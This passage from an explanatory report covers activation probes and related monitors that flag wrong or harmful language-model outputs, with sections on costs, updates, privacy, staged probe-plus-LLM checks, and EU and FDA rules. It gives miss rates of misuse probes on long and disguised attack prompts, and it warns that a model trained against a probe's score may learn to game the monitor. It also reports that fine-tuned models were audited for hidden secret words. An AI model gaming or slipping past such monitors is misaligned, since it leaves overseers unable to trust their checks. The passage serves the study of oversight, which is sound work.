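| Route | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 1,415 | 97 returned |
| Answered after a vote | 2,237 | 423 returned |
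| Declined | 845 | 757 withheld |

The returned answers were 85.8% accurate, up from 69.5% for the models alone, and the total number of right answers stayed almost the same. The system generated an average of 4.34 answers per question. When it generated them one after another, the median time per question on the researchers' machine rose from 1.7 to 7.6 seconds.

They also compared the edit-based score with a probe, running 16-bit copies of two of the models outside the restricted software to get the activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.756 on one and 0.832 on the other, and the edit-based score's differed by less than 0.03 on both. With about 900 answers per model, differences this small could be chance. Averaging the two rankings gave an AUROC about 0.04 higher than the probe's alone. In this setting, predicting without the activations lost little accuracy but required several times as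 much computation.

These results cover only mathematics. A pharmacy could try reversing the order of the two drugs in a question, which should not change whether they are safe together, but Jung and Chang did not test edits like this. An organisation that runs its own model can also switch to software that returns activations. One that rents a model can negotiate with the developer, or try a probe on an open model given the same questions, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

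### Getting correctness labels

A correctness probe needs graded answers, and in medicine and law the graders are expensive. Santra and colleagues could train their detectors because courts had already decided thousands of cases. A pending appeal has no label until the court rules, which may take months. Outcomes can also be misleading labels, since a patient may recover despite bad advice and a higher court may overturn a judgment. Experts may also disagree, as the physicians in the triage study did before they settled on a verdict.

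Training on cheap data first and then adding a few examples from the deployed system can reduce the cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* for a different target, conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote and labelled their training data, and the researchers checked samples of its labels on the test data by hand. Adding 32 examples from the intended setting improved the probes.

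Stakes were easier to label than correctness would be, because a reader can usually tell from a conversation whether much is at stake. The researchers also discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. A language model that labels answers right or wrong may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, so experts would have to check more of its labels.

Expert labels are more useful if experts also grade a small random sample of the answers that the predictor did not flag. If they see only flagged answers, nobody learns which errors the predictor misses, and those errors can't be used to retrain the probe. It also helps to save the reference answer along with the expert's mark, because it can be used to grade the next model if it is still correct.

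### Storage and computing costs

Computing a probe's score costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. Storing them is another matter. For a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each would take up the following space:

| What the organisation stores | Space for 10,000 questions |
|---|---|
| One activation per question | 82 megabytes |
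| Every token at one layer | 41 gigabytes |
| Every token at every layer | 1.3 terabytes |

An organisation can avoid most of this by computing the score while the model runs and then discarding the activations. If it needs them later to train a new probe, it can run the saved questions through the model again.

Training a probe on long documents, such as many annual reports and court files, takes a lot of computing resources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked with prompts of up to a million tokens, and the activations for the full set did not fit in their processors' memory. Because data had to be moved in and out, training took 22 times the resources it took with short prompts. They reduced this by training on short prompts and changing how the probe combines information from different tokens.

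### Retesting after an update

Duan and Tsatsos's tests showed that fine-tuning can damage a probe or shift its threshold. Jung and Chang also advise choosing new thresholds after any change to the software, the precision of the weights, the generation settings or the type of question. They had chosen each threshold so that at least 95% of immediate answers would be right on the four models used for fitting. On the fifth model, the share of right answers was sometimes much lower, falling to 83.4% for one model.

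A probe is quick to retrain once somebody has graded the new model's answers, but a verbaliser, which writes descriptions of activations, is not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbaliser for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit. It therefore tests old verbalisers, without retraining them, on 12 copies that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalisers named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. An old verbaliser can still find something new in an updated model, but an auditor can't assume it will find everything it would have found before the update.

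The organisation can prepare for updates by asking its supplier for notice of changes and running the old version until the new one has passed its tests. Developers should be careful about using a predictor's score as a training signal, because the model may learn to produce activations that score well without giving better answers. If that happens, the score is no longer informative.

### Protecting patient and client data

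Activations can reveal what was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of activations included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the text gave clues to them, and some quoted sentences from the text word for word. A hospital that removes names from its records but keeps the activations computed from the originals may therefore still be storing identifiable information.

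The safest approach is to compute the score on the same secure system as the model, keep the score and delete the activations. If an outside auditor needs activations, the hospital should protect them as carefully as the patient records they came from. Removing personal details before the model runs also helps, and Kramár and colleagues used user traffic with these details removed. However, the model may need some of them to answer a clinical question correctly.

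### What developers run in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They also cite research at Anthropic that found that probes can detect misuse with little compute. But these probes detect requests for help with things like cyberattacks, not wrong answers. No developer seems to have published a comparable account of a correctness probe in production.

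A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so it fails on long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request score 20 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.98, so the probe misses it. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 20 in both cases. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests uses a weighted version of this windowed average.

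The table compares it with two other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
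| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging could also fail for correctness probes. Wang's probes for financial answers averaged activations over everything the model wrote, so one wrong step in a very long answer might barely change the score. Taking the highest score instead risks false alarms, because longer texts offer more chances for them. One probe that did this flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

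When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% means that most alarms are false. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to limit false alarms, counting one on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A hospital or a court would usually treat a miss as worse than a false alarm.

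### Cheap probes with a costlier second check

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as a classifier. This makes a staged design attractive, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the system lets the request through.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the request as an attack.
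- Between the two, it asks a language model to decide.

Using the probe but sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version of this design also outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit in detecting high-stakes conversations. Their probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B and used about a millionth of the compute of the language models they were compared with. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Combining a probe with a language model generally worked better than using the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

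The rule for choosing uncertain cases would need to change if the predictor were used to predict correctness. Under that rule, the language model checked the conversations with scores closest to the median. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly between the two groups. If only 5% of a model's answers are wrong, the median falls among the right answers, and the second check would mostly examine answers that don't need it. The second check should instead cover cases with scores near the threshold at which a review becomes worthwhile.

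A conversation about a child's overdose is high-stakes even if the model's answer is perfect, so a stakes probe can't replace a correctness probe. But it could complement one by helping to set a stricter threshold for review on dangerous questions. None of these studies tested that combination.

In a system that predicts correctness, a stronger model could do the second check and an expert the third. Asking the same model again would miss the errors it repeats. Automatic correction is not yet a good substitute for the expert, because steering fixed few of the missed hazards in the triage test.

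### What the law asks

The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that help courts interpret facts and law. As adopted in 2024, the Act also classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the devices need an independent assessment. A tool that only pulls figures from annual reports would probably not qualify.

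Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider's instructions for use must include the accuracy and how it was measured. According to the *National Law Review* (July 2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws.

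Neither article mentions activations or probes. A provider could use a risk score to support human oversight, but a good AUROC would not by itself prove that the system complies. The Act comes closest to requiring access in Annex VII, which covers assessments by independent bodies. If other ways of checking a system have proved insufficient, the assessing body can request access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, and could then compute activations itself. A hospital or bank that only uses the model does not have this right.

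US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI device software is not binding. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe their model, show how well the device performs, including in different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it after release. Under separate guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can have specified updates authorised in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. A manufacturer could include a probe in its monitoring or its update tests, but neither document requires access to activations or allows a probe to replace evidence that the device itself works.

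US law does not count some software that advises health professionals as a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A probe's score would do little to meet this condition, because it estimates the risk of an error without giving the professional any reasons to examine.
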